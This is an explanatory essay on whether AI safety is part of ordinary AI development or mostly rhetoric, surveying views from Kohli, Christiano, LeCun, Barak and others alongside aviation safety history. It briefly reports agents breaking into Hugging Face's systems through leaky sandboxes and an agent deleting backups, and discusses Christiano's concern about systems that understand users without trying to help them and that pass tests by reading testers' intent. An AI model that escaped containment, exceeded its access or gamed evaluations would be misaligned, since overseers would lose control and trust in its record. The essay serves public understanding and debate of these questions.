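# Is AI safety already part of AI development, and is talk about it mostly rhetoric?

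## The two claims and what each could mean

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing harm from AI systems. It began in universities and small institutes, and now also has staff in government bodies and the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers problems from biased or false answers to the possibility that a future system escapes human control. In September 2026 it became a national political issue in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down.

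Two common replies to such warnings deny that safety needs its own discussion. The built-in view holds that making AI safe is part of making it work, so it needs no separate field or public debate. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed this view when he called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. The rhetoric view holds that public talk about AI safety is insincere, self-serving or without effect on what companies do. For example, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors how important their own work is.

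Each reply runs together several claims that need different evidence, and a few technical terms are necessary to pull them apart.

### How developers make and measure these systems

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually followed. With natural logarithms, this quantity is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.61 when *p* is 0.01. Over trillions of word-pieces, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. The formula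 doesn't take harm into account, so training treats a recipe for poison in the text the same way as a recipe for soup.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and complete tasks. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the main techniques. Developers can train the model on examples of good answers so that it produces similar ones. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which people or another model judge which outputs are better, and training makes that kind of output more likely. Progress in capability depends more and more on post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

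An AI agent can do harm more directly than a model that only answers questions, which does harm mainly through the person who reads the answers. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, and that runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result as new text and bases its next action on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe agency, roughly, as the ability to take sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision.

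Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Capability is what a model can do, measured by its success on tasks. Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers specified. Alignment is how far its behaviour follows what its developers and users intend. According to heise online, the same general-purpose models that do well on complex problems fail at simple ones such as counting objects, so high capability does not guarantee reliability. Neither guarantees safety, which is the absence of serious harm from a system, whether through accident, misuse or the system's own conduct. For example, a model that writes working malicious code whenever a fraudster asks is capable and reliable but unsafe.

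### Three versions of the built-in view

The conceptual version is a claim about words, that an unsafe system does not count as a working one. Suppose a company tells an agent to free space on a server and the agent deletes the backups. It would be odd to say that the agent did the job well but had a safety problem. Huang's advice to companies has this form. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports that he listed safety with functionality and capability as things a company must be confident of before it releases a product.

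The conceptual version is hard to dispute and settles little because it only defines the engineer's goal. It doesn't show that existing methods reach that goal, or that anyone has checked for the harm in question. It also doesn't imply that safety needs no specialists. Aviation has safety engineers, accident investigators and regulators, even though everyone agrees that an airliner that crashes isn't a working airliner.

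The technical version holds that the techniques that make a model useful also make it safe, so progress on one brings progress on the other. An obvious reason to believe this is that developers use the same kinds of post-training to teach a model to carry out some requests and refuse others. But the claim is empirical, and it would be false if training for success on tasks made harmful behaviour more common, or if safety training made a model much less useful.

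It also matters whether safety is said to be built into the model or into the product as a whole. The second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, describes a strategy called defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that less damage results if one fails. A filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a monitor that watches what an agent does, is part of the product and does not come from the training that made the model useful. Safety may therefore be built into a product without being built into its model.

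The economic version says that developers will make AI safe because customers, courts and the cost of accidents force them to. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued this in a post on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's call to slow down. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his central premise that "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". According to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*, he added that companies face "significant" liability for harm and that any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind.

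The economic version can be true without the technical one. Safety could be a separate, expensive line of work that companies pay for because the alternative costs more. Safety methods could also exist, and a company in a hurry could still skip them. The economic version holds only if harm reaches someone who can stop paying or sue, and soon enough to matter. CNA notes that Zuckerberg's post came weeks after Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A settlement that large is a real incentive, but it came more than a decade after the products launched.

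Speakers often mix different versions of a claim in one sentence. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as writing that trust and alignment are "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that set agents and models apart. This combines a conceptual claim, that alignment is a capability, with a forecast that it will decide which products win. Calling alignment a capability doesn't support the forecast.

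### Three versions of the rhetoric view

In the insincerity version of the rhetoric claim, the speakers do not believe what they say. The investor Steve Eisman, who profited from the 2008 financial crisis, told CNBC that AI companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation", Asianet Newsable reports. If so, they presumably do not believe in the crisis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, thinks the fear is real but the forecast is wrong. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as fantasy, yet he values Coxon's posts for showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking.

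The self-interest version is that the talk benefits those who do it, whether or not they believe it, by making the product look powerful or by inviting rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that bind them to their own advantage. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings "can double as a sales pitch", which leaves open that they may also be honest.

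Another version of the claim is that the speeches are idle talk and change nothing that the companies do. The New Republic compares Amodei's warnings with the conduct of oil producers, which began to echo climate scientists and publish plans for a "net-zero" transition once governments seemed ready to act. This charge could be true even if no executive lied, because executives can believe their own warnings and still run their companies as before.

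These three claims are independent. A firm that sells flood barriers may warn of floods, believe the warning and profit from it. The staff of an AI company may be frightened of their own product but release it anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one. A company that publishes a testing policy purely for publicity may then have to hire testers and wait for their results. So we can't conclude that a company is lying because it profits from a warning, and we can infer little about its conduct from its sincerity. Nor does any of the three claims bear directly on whether the warning is true, since a self-interested speaker can still be right about the danger.

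### Holding both views at once

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, largely holds both views. In an interview with Time (*Yann LeCun*), he compares AI with airliners, which became safe through decades of careful engineering. Fortune (2025) reports that when Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used AI, he told an alarmed US senator, "You’re being played by people who want regulatory capture". The two views fit together well enough, because if engineers will deal with the danger in the normal course of their work, a loud public campaign about it looks as though it must have some other purpose.

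That inference is too quick, because the campaigners may be mistaken, and LeCun himself has moved between the possibilities. In a post that The Decoder covered, he said that Amodei fears AI and keeps building it either because he is dishonest or morally corrupt, or because he has a superiority complex. By October 2026, in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he was calling Amodei "completely deluded" and the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". These descriptions imply that Amodei believes what he says and that talk of extinction is a poor way to sell AI. In that interview, LeCun keeps only one part of the rhetoric view, the complaint that people who work on AI safety usually "have an agenda to push".

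Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, also holds both views. He wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems" and calls the warnings of September 2026 a "wave of PR", Asianet Newsable reports.

The two claims are hard to hold together when companies describe their own safety work. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and he called this part of the company's "day-to-day work". If the economic version is right, and customers and courts force companies to do safety work, then his statement is a plain report of ordinary product development, which outsiders could in principle check. Someone who holds that view cannot also treat every statement about safety work as empty.

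Two narrower versions of the rhetoric view avoid this problem. In the first, only predictions of catastrophe count as rhetoric, and descriptions of safeguards do not. In the second, talk about safety is rhetoric only in the sense that it is idle. Companies do the work because the market demands it, so speeches about it may be accurate and still add nothing.

### Which harm?

Much of the dispute arises because people mean different harms by "safety". An accident is harm that nobody wanted, such as the deleted backups. Misuse is harm that a person wants and a model helps cause. Harm can also come from a system's own conduct, when a model acts against its instructions, for instance by exceeding the access its operators allowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the field in a similar way, with chapters on malicious use and on malfunctions, and it puts both unreliability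 and loss of control under malfunctions. It also covers systemic risks, such as effects on employment, which no single faulty system causes.

Other writers define safety differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as the avoidance of unintended harm, which leaves out harm that a user intends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus among researchers. Some define the field by catastrophes from future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which finds and reduces hazards in engineered systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves argue for counting all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. Which view people find plausible depends a lot on the definition they use. The built-in view is almost true by definition to someone who thinks of safety engineering, but someone who has human extinction in mind will think it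 avoids the question. A person chiefly worried about surveillance or lost jobs may well regard talk of extinction as a distraction, as Jacobin does and Marcus partly does.

The strength of Zuckerberg's argument from customers depends on the kind of harm. It is strong for accidents that hurt the customer, who can take the business elsewhere, but weak for misuse. An agent that helps a fraudster satisfies its user, and the victim was never a customer. Mathur explains alignment as behaviour that accords with users' intentions, and a model could be perfectly aligned in that sense and still help the fraudster. Only Zuckerberg's other incentive, liability, applies to such a case. Customers would certainly object to a model that acts against instructions, but they have no say over what happens inside a company before release.

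People can also agree on an event and disagree about which kind of harm it was. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". On his account, the break-in was an engineering accident, and the remedy is a better sandbox. People who think the agents exceeded their authority will want a better sandbox too, but they will also want models that stay inside a sandbox even when its flaws would let them out.

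## The case that safety is part of making AI work

LeCun's remedy for the Hugging Face break-in, a better sandbox, fits his belief that safety comes with competent engineering. People who share that belief usually defend it by comparing AI with an older technology that the public now trusts, most often bridges or jet engines. They use bridges to argue about what safety is and jet engines to argue about how engineers achieve it. The histories of both technologies fit that belief less well than its defenders tend to assume.

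### The bridge argument

In 2019 Pushmeet Kohli led a team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) that looked for hidden failures in machine-learning systems. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with him from the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The host, Robert Wiblin, compared AI development to bridge building, where nobody divides a project between the people who build the bridge and a few specialists who keep it from falling down. Kohli agreed and added that machine learning and the problem of robustness "are not different from each other".

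His reason concerns how developers tell a machine what to do. A traditional programmer writes out each step. In supervised learning, the developer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs, and training finds a function that fits them. The examples cover only a small part of the behaviour the developer wants. An image classifier that labels photographs very accurately may still label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. A machine-learning researcher would call this defect poor generalisation, and a safety researcher would call the same defect a hazard. The argument can be set out in premises as follows.

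1. A developer who trains a system on examples specifies only part of the behaviour that he or she wants.
2. A system that fits the examples but departs from the developer's intention elsewhere has not learned the task.
3. Machine learning as a whole is an attempt to close that gap.
4. Unsafe behaviour is a case of the same gap.
5. So research that makes AI safe is part of the research that makes AI work.

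If this is right, it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research", a suggestion that Wiblin and Harris attribute to Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because it makes safety a matter of meeting a specification, which somebody has to write. Kohli's team worked on formal verification, which tests a whole region of inputs at once, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by less than a set amount. The method calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in that region. Kohli compared the region to a room, which contains infinitely many points but can be enclosed by six equations, for the walls, floor and ceiling. If only one label is possible within the calculated limits, no image in the region can fool the network. But engineers "can only verify what you can specify", as he put it, and he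 thought specification was the more critical problem. He wasn't sure what language anyone would use to write the specification for a system that could attempt almost any task.

Kohli also rejected the idea that safety work holds back progress. He asked Wiblin to imagine driving a car around the planet. A seat belt hardly matters over one kilometre, but the drivers who finish the whole trip will be the ones who wore it. If *p* is the chance of death per kilometre, the chance of surviving *n* kilometres is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 100,000 without a belt and half that with one. Over 40,000 kilometres, about the length of the equator, the chance of survival is 67% without the belt and 82% with it. A company that wants to run an agent for millions of steps has the same reason to care about small failure rates.

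Even so, DeepMind divided the work. A second group, the technical AGI safety team, studied problems that might come with much more powerful systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most tasks. Kohli described the two groups as sister teams that shared techniques. Work on bridges is divided too. After the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, the United States introduced national inspection standards, and inspectors who had no part in designing the country's bridges now check them regularly.

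### Christiano's reply

A few weeks after the Kohli episode, Wiblin put its main claims to Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed with much of what he heard. He saw a "tight linkage" between making systems capable and getting them to do what people want, and he thought a good solution was more likely than not. He was enthusiastic about verification and about adversarial testing, in which one program searches for inputs that make another fail, though he pointed out that the search won't find every such input.

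Christiano's main objection was about timing. If a piece of ordinary AI research brings every later advance in capability and safety forward by one year, dangerous systems arrive a year earlier, but with the same safety methods that would have accompanied them a year later. The research has helped with safety in the everyday sense, but the world is no better prepared for the danger. Christiano wanted differential progress, meaning work that moves safety forward relative to capability. By that measure, he said, the average contribution of AI work is zero almost by definition.

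Christiano also distinguished between failures that stop a product from selling and failures that could do lasting damage. A system that misunderstands its user is a poor product, so developers will fix it. Understanding what a user wants is also a capability that will improve as models do. He worried about systems that understand what people want "but aren't trying to help" them get it. Such systems might sell well for as long as helping their users served their own ends. He put the chance of losing most of the value of the future through failures of this kind in the "tens of percent".

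So Christiano can accept most of Kohli's argument and still want a separate field. Even if all safety work improves products, product work may not cover all of safety, because developers choose their problems by what customers notice. How much this gap matters depends on whether the worrying system is a real possibility, which neither man could show in 2019. Later training experiments provide some evidence (see "Whether training a model to be useful also makes it safe").

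### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun argues that it is too early to worry about the alignment of superhuman AI. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares it to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, when no turbojet existed. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. Engineers made jets safe by "iterative refinement", building them, watching how they failed and correcting the design. He expects the same with AI, and he accepts that slightly wrong designs may hurt some people along the way, as those of cars and aeroplanes did. He told Time that engineers have not begun to solve the problem because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. A Time editor added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

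He does have a proposal for the design. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, set out a system that plans its actions in place of producing them one word-piece at a time. A perception module first estimates the present state of the world, *s*₀. A world model, which is a network trained to predict consequences, then calculates the next state from the present state and a possible action: *s*ₜ₊₁ = *W*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The system runs the world model forward over many possible sequences of actions and searches for the sequence that makes the total cost lowest:

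*C*(final state) + *G*(*s*₁) + *G*(*s*₂) + … + *G*(final state)

Here *C* is the task cost, which measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and *G* is the guardrail cost, which rises when a predicted state is harmful. The designers fix *G*, and the system cannot change it. Control engineers already use this scheme, which they call model predictive control. For long tasks, LeCun stacks several world models. A plan to travel from New York to Paris starts with a rough subgoal, such as reaching the airport, and a lower level turns that into going down to the street and taking a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level.

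Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route across a playground, with a task cost of 2, or a longer route along the road, with a task cost of 5. If the world model predicts that the robot would hit a child on the short route, *G* adds 100 to that route and the robot takes the road. If the model fails to predict the collision, *G* adds nothing and the robot crosses the playground. The guardrail therefore works only against harms that the world model predicts and the cost function counts as harms. If the costs are simply added, a large enough gain on the task can also outweigh the guardrail, so a rule that must never be broken has to be an absolute limit on the search.

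LeCun's lecture lists both difficulties among its "problems to solve", under learning the cost functions and planning with inaccurate world models. So when he says that guardrails can make a system safe "by construction", he is describing what the design would achieve once other research had succeeded. He expects to align such systems through trial and error in sandboxes, and he compares writing guardrails to writing laws. The comparison is apt, but it makes the task look harder, because legislatures constantly amend laws and courts settle what they mean.

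LeCun doesn't claim that the systems companies now sell have this kind of safety. In the Harvard lecture he called large language models uncontrollable and offered a formula much like the seat-belt formula. If each word-piece has a chance *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, that is 37%. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model never recovers from one, though a model that checks its work can recover. Still, LeCun concluded that only a major redesign would fix the problem.

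By 2026 LeCun's position had changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation for the journal *Daedalus*, he argued that a pure language model cannot plan because it does no search, and that intelligence beyond the human level is "still a scientific question" which more computing power won't answer. He thinks a future system should also be able to predict how reliable its own predictions are, which would help with the playground problem because the robot could avoid routes it was unsure of. He also thinks people will remain the bosses of such systems, as professors direct doctoral students who may be cleverer than they are. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

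Developers are now building agents on the models he considers uncontrollable, so his reassurance depends on his forecast that language models will never become powerful enough for their lack of control to be catastrophic. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said that trying to reach superintelligence by training ever larger language models is "just never going to work". If he's wrong about that, his view that these models can't be controlled is a reason for alarm. Even if he's right, a system far short of superintelligence can do serious damage, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

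### The economic argument

Kohli and LeCun explain how engineers could make AI safe, but they leave open whether companies will pay for it. The argument that companies will pay has four steps.

1. As people give AI systems more important work, failures become more expensive.
2. Customers will avoid agents that act against them, and courts will make developers pay for harm.
3. Safety improves, as other capabilities do, when developers spend more on it.
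4. So developers will buy the safety that each use requires.

The second step of the argument is Zuckerberg's. "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest defence of the whole argument. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which they think will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They distinguish inventing better models from building useful products, and both from the slow changes in work and law that let people use those products. A model may improve within months, but a hospital or a bank takes far longer to trust it, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

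Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption as a safeguard. They expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gives it consequential ones, so one that misreads its instructions in dangerous ways should fail early, before it can do much harm. In the self-driving car market, carelessness did hurt a company's business. In October 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Its rival Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept growing.

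The two Princeton authors would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters and bank checks, so they don't conclude that models themselves need to be safe. A model asked to draft a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They also want regulation, and they warn that companies may race to the bottom in industries where the public bears the harm. Their version of the built-in view therefore gives governments a large role. They narrowed it further in late 2025, in a joint essay with the main forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario of rapid and possibly fatal AI progress. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, and that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon.

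Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts more of the economic argument than most safety researchers do but rejects its conclusion. He writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities" and that safety will become essential to models' usefulness as developers turn them into agents. He grants that more resources will bring more safety, but his first thesis is that "AI safety will not be solved on its own", because markets and institutions adapt slowly and the technical work also takes time.

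Barak takes an example from computer security. Programs use a hash function to produce a short fingerprint of a file, so that changes to the file can be detected. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in one such function, MD5, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004. Many systems still used it in 2020, although their owners had an incentive to replace it and a replacement was available. He concludes that developers must build safety into training, use and monitoring before the need is pressing, and must always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on it.

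Barak's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about how much time institutions will have to adapt. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, institutions will have decades. Barak expects models to match people in technical ability within two to four years of January 2025, though he too suspects that the economic effects will take significantly longer. Institutions would have to adapt between those two points, and the economic argument is weaker if that period is short.

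### Reliable and still unsafe

In Kohli's argument, a safe system is one that meets its specification. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied accidents in aircraft, spacecraft and medical machines, rejects this view. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. For example, a lift that often fails to move is unreliable but may be safe.

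One of her cases, taken from the chemical-safety writer Trevor Kletz, concerns a computer that controlled the flow of catalyst into a chemical reactor and the flow of cooling water through a condenser. Its designers had programmed it to respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every setting as it was, so that the operators could investigate. One day a sensor signalled that the oil in a gearbox was low, just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low setting, as programmed. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened as designed, and the contents of the reactor escaped into the air.

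The software, the sensor and the valve all worked as specified, so testing each one separately against its specification would not have revealed the danger. The fault was in a rule that was usually sensible but dangerous at that moment.

Kohli could reply that the specification was incomplete, and that a better one would have required cooling whenever catalyst was present. That is true, and it preserves the conceptual claim, but finding the missing requirement is different work from checking that a system meets its specification. Leveson's method begins with the losses people want to avoid and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. For each command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. The resulting list includes "fails to increase the water after adding catalyst" before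 anyone builds the plant. A team whose only goal is a working reactor could draw up the same list, but it may well not think to, because on an ordinary day the reactor works without it.

The bridge argument therefore supports making safety part of AI development, since a hazard analyst who comes in after a plant is finished can change very little. But safety remains a distinct task, with its own methods and people responsible for it, so the argument supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it.

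### How flying became safe

In Time, LeCun mocked the idea that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers on it without testing it first. The actual history is less reassuring, because de Havilland tested the British Comet, the first jet airliner, extensively before it entered service in 1952, and two Comets still broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing all 56 people aboard. Investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate repeated flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland had done its own fatigue tests, but on a section that had earlier withstood a much higher pressure. That pressure had strengthened the metal around the openings, which made the design look more durable than it was. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service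 in 1958.

Aviation authorities built institutions around this kind of learning. In 1951 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the principle that accident investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can use it to carry passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise regulators as well as manufacturers. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to a NASA-run system, so the industry learns from those as well as from crashes.

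The first of Barak's two figures for the result is about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. This matches the Dutch consultancy To70's estimate for large passenger aircraft in 2017, an exceptionally good year. ICAO, which counts a broader set of flights, recorded 10 fatal accidents in about 37 million scheduled commercial departures in 2024, or one in 3.7 million. Barak's figure is therefore better read as a record than as a typical rate, though both rates are very low.

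Barak also estimates that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold, or a halving every seven and a half years. In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Flights have also grown longer, so the fall per kilometre should be larger, and Barak's estimate looks about right.

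LeCun is correct that repeated refinement made flying safe, but manufacturers did that refining under outside pressure, not just because they wanted to sell good aircraft. Outsiders could ground a fleet, demand evidence and publish findings that embarrassed the manufacturer. The record supports the technical half of LeCun's analogy much better than it supports Zuckerberg's trust in incentives.

### The 737 MAX

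A more recent failure shows that a manufacturer's incentives can work against safety even under that system. In the 2010s Boeing wanted to fit larger engines to its best-selling 737 without requiring pilots to retrain on a simulator, because the retraining would have made the new MAX model more expensive for airlines. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

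The new engines made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, the software responded to a false reading as its designers had specified.

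Boeing had every incentive in the economic argument. Its customers cared intensely about crashes, its reputation was at stake, and victims' families could sue. By January 2020 the company put the cost of the affair at more than $18 billion. But when its managers made their choices, those costs were uncertain and years away, while the savings on training were definite and immediate. The regulator, the FAA, also hesitated. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. American authorities grounded the MAX only after the second crash, two days after China did.

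Defenders of the built-in view can fairly answer that aviation did correct itself. Investigators identified the cause, Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors, and the FAA kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months. But aviation had an independent investigator, a licensing authority and half a century of practice. The economic argument depends on AI companies doing as well with much less oversight and experience.

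### When failure is a good teacher

Learning from failure worked in aviation because four conditions held. People could see the failures. Society survived each one, although passengers often died. Investigators could reproduce what had gone wrong, and manufacturers had time to fix the design before the same fault killed many more people. The last condition nearly failed for the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes less than five months apart.

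Many AI failures are easy to notice, such as an agent deleting a database. Kohli compared AI to the operating systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which crashed constantly until decades of testing and verification made crashes rare. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that faults show up in minor uses before major ones. Christiano's answer is that a system could understand what people want without sharing their aims. It might do well on every minor task because it understood what its testers were looking for, so a good record would be weak evidence of how it would act with more power. Misuse can also stay hidden, because users who succeed at it do not want to report it.

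People disagree most sharply about whether humanity would survive a serious AI failure. LeCun expects mistakes on the scale of car and aeroplane accidents, and in his Harvard lecture he imagines the "Good Guys' AI police" dealing with any dangerous system that a criminal builds. Christiano thinks that if people delegated work to many AI systems and those failed together, the result could be "really unrecoverably bad". Barak thinks catastrophic harm is possible but argues that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence. If Christiano is right about even one kind of failure, the turbojet comparison doesn't apply to it, because nobody would be in a position to investigate afterwards.

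Reproducing a failure may be easier with AI than with aircraft. Engineers can save a model, its inputs and the random numbers it used, then run the same episode again without having to recover any wreckage. It is harder to know whether the lesson will apply to the next model. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so what developers learn now will stay relevant. LeCun relies most on learning by experience, yet he expects a different architecture, which would make much of today's experience with language models obsolete. Barak also points out that aviation has a simple measure of success, a safe landing, whereas a general system can go wrong in as many ways as intelligence can be used.

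The case also depends on how much time there is to correct mistakes. In 2024 LeCun put human-level AI "years to decades" away and expected machines with the abilities of a cat or a dog to come first, which would leave room for many rounds of correction. Barak compares AI to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, and says it does not have the 50 years that aviation took. A reply to LeCun in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* argues that the real disagreement is about how much warning people will get, and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it couldn't make its systems safe. It also separates two claims that LeCun's side tends to merge: that there is no threat, and that people will see the threat and stop. Someone who relies on the second claim has a reason to want measurements that would reveal the danger and institutions that could order a halt,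 both of which aviation acquired only after people had died.

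## The case that safety talk is mostly rhetoric

People who want such measurements and institutions usually begin by warning about AI, and many of the best-known warnings now come from companies that sell it. Critics of those companies make four charges: that the warnings advertise the product, that they invite rules protecting large firms, that they draw attention away from harm AI already does, and that the companies race to develop AI despite their own warnings. The critics include socialists, venture capitalists and a White House adviser, who disagree about what should happen instead.

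### Danger as advertising

According to the marketing charge, warnings that AI could kill everyone help sell it, because buyers can infer that a machine that powerful must also be capable of office work. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gives the example of answering work emails. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at enormous valuations, so they need investors to believe that the product has no equal. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* likewise discusses the warnings alongside record fundraising. One of its examples is a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that by the end of 2028 an AI system will probably be able to build a better version of itself unaided. Such a forecast may encourage investors to buy even if it also gives regulators a reason to intervene.

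An AI company's warning about its own technology can be better marketing than a boast, because it sounds like an admission. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s, which found that speakers persuade educated or sceptical audiences better when they admit weaknesses in their own case. Newspapers also publicise the warnings for free. Investors can value a company for how powerful its AI is without marking it down for the danger, because the harm would fall on everybody while the profits go to shareholders.

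Warning about a product's dangers can work as marketing only if those dangers come from the product's power. An AI company gains nothing by announcing that its chatbot invents court cases. If safety talk is mostly marketing, executives should talk much more readily about extinction than about their products' stupid mistakes. If they were equally frank about both, that would be evidence against the marketing explanation.

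Critics often call such warnings criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong", and Jacobin quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mainly complaining about critics outside the companies. For example, a writer might condemn a social network for its power to steer people's behaviour, but in doing so repeat the network's sales pitch to advertisers without checking whether the advertisements work. Vinsel made the same complaint about an alarmed newspaper essay on AI by Tristan Harris, Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him as saying that Harris and Harari "bloviate free of empirical inquiry".

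In September 2026 Jacobin's Richard Seymour applied the term to people inside the companies. That is a different accusation, because insiders have used the systems they describe, so a critic has to give some reason to think their claims are inflated. Seymour's reason concerns the word "goal". He accepts that people may loosely call accurate prediction a language model's goal. But he thinks it is hype when theorists of catastrophe then treat that goal as a cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

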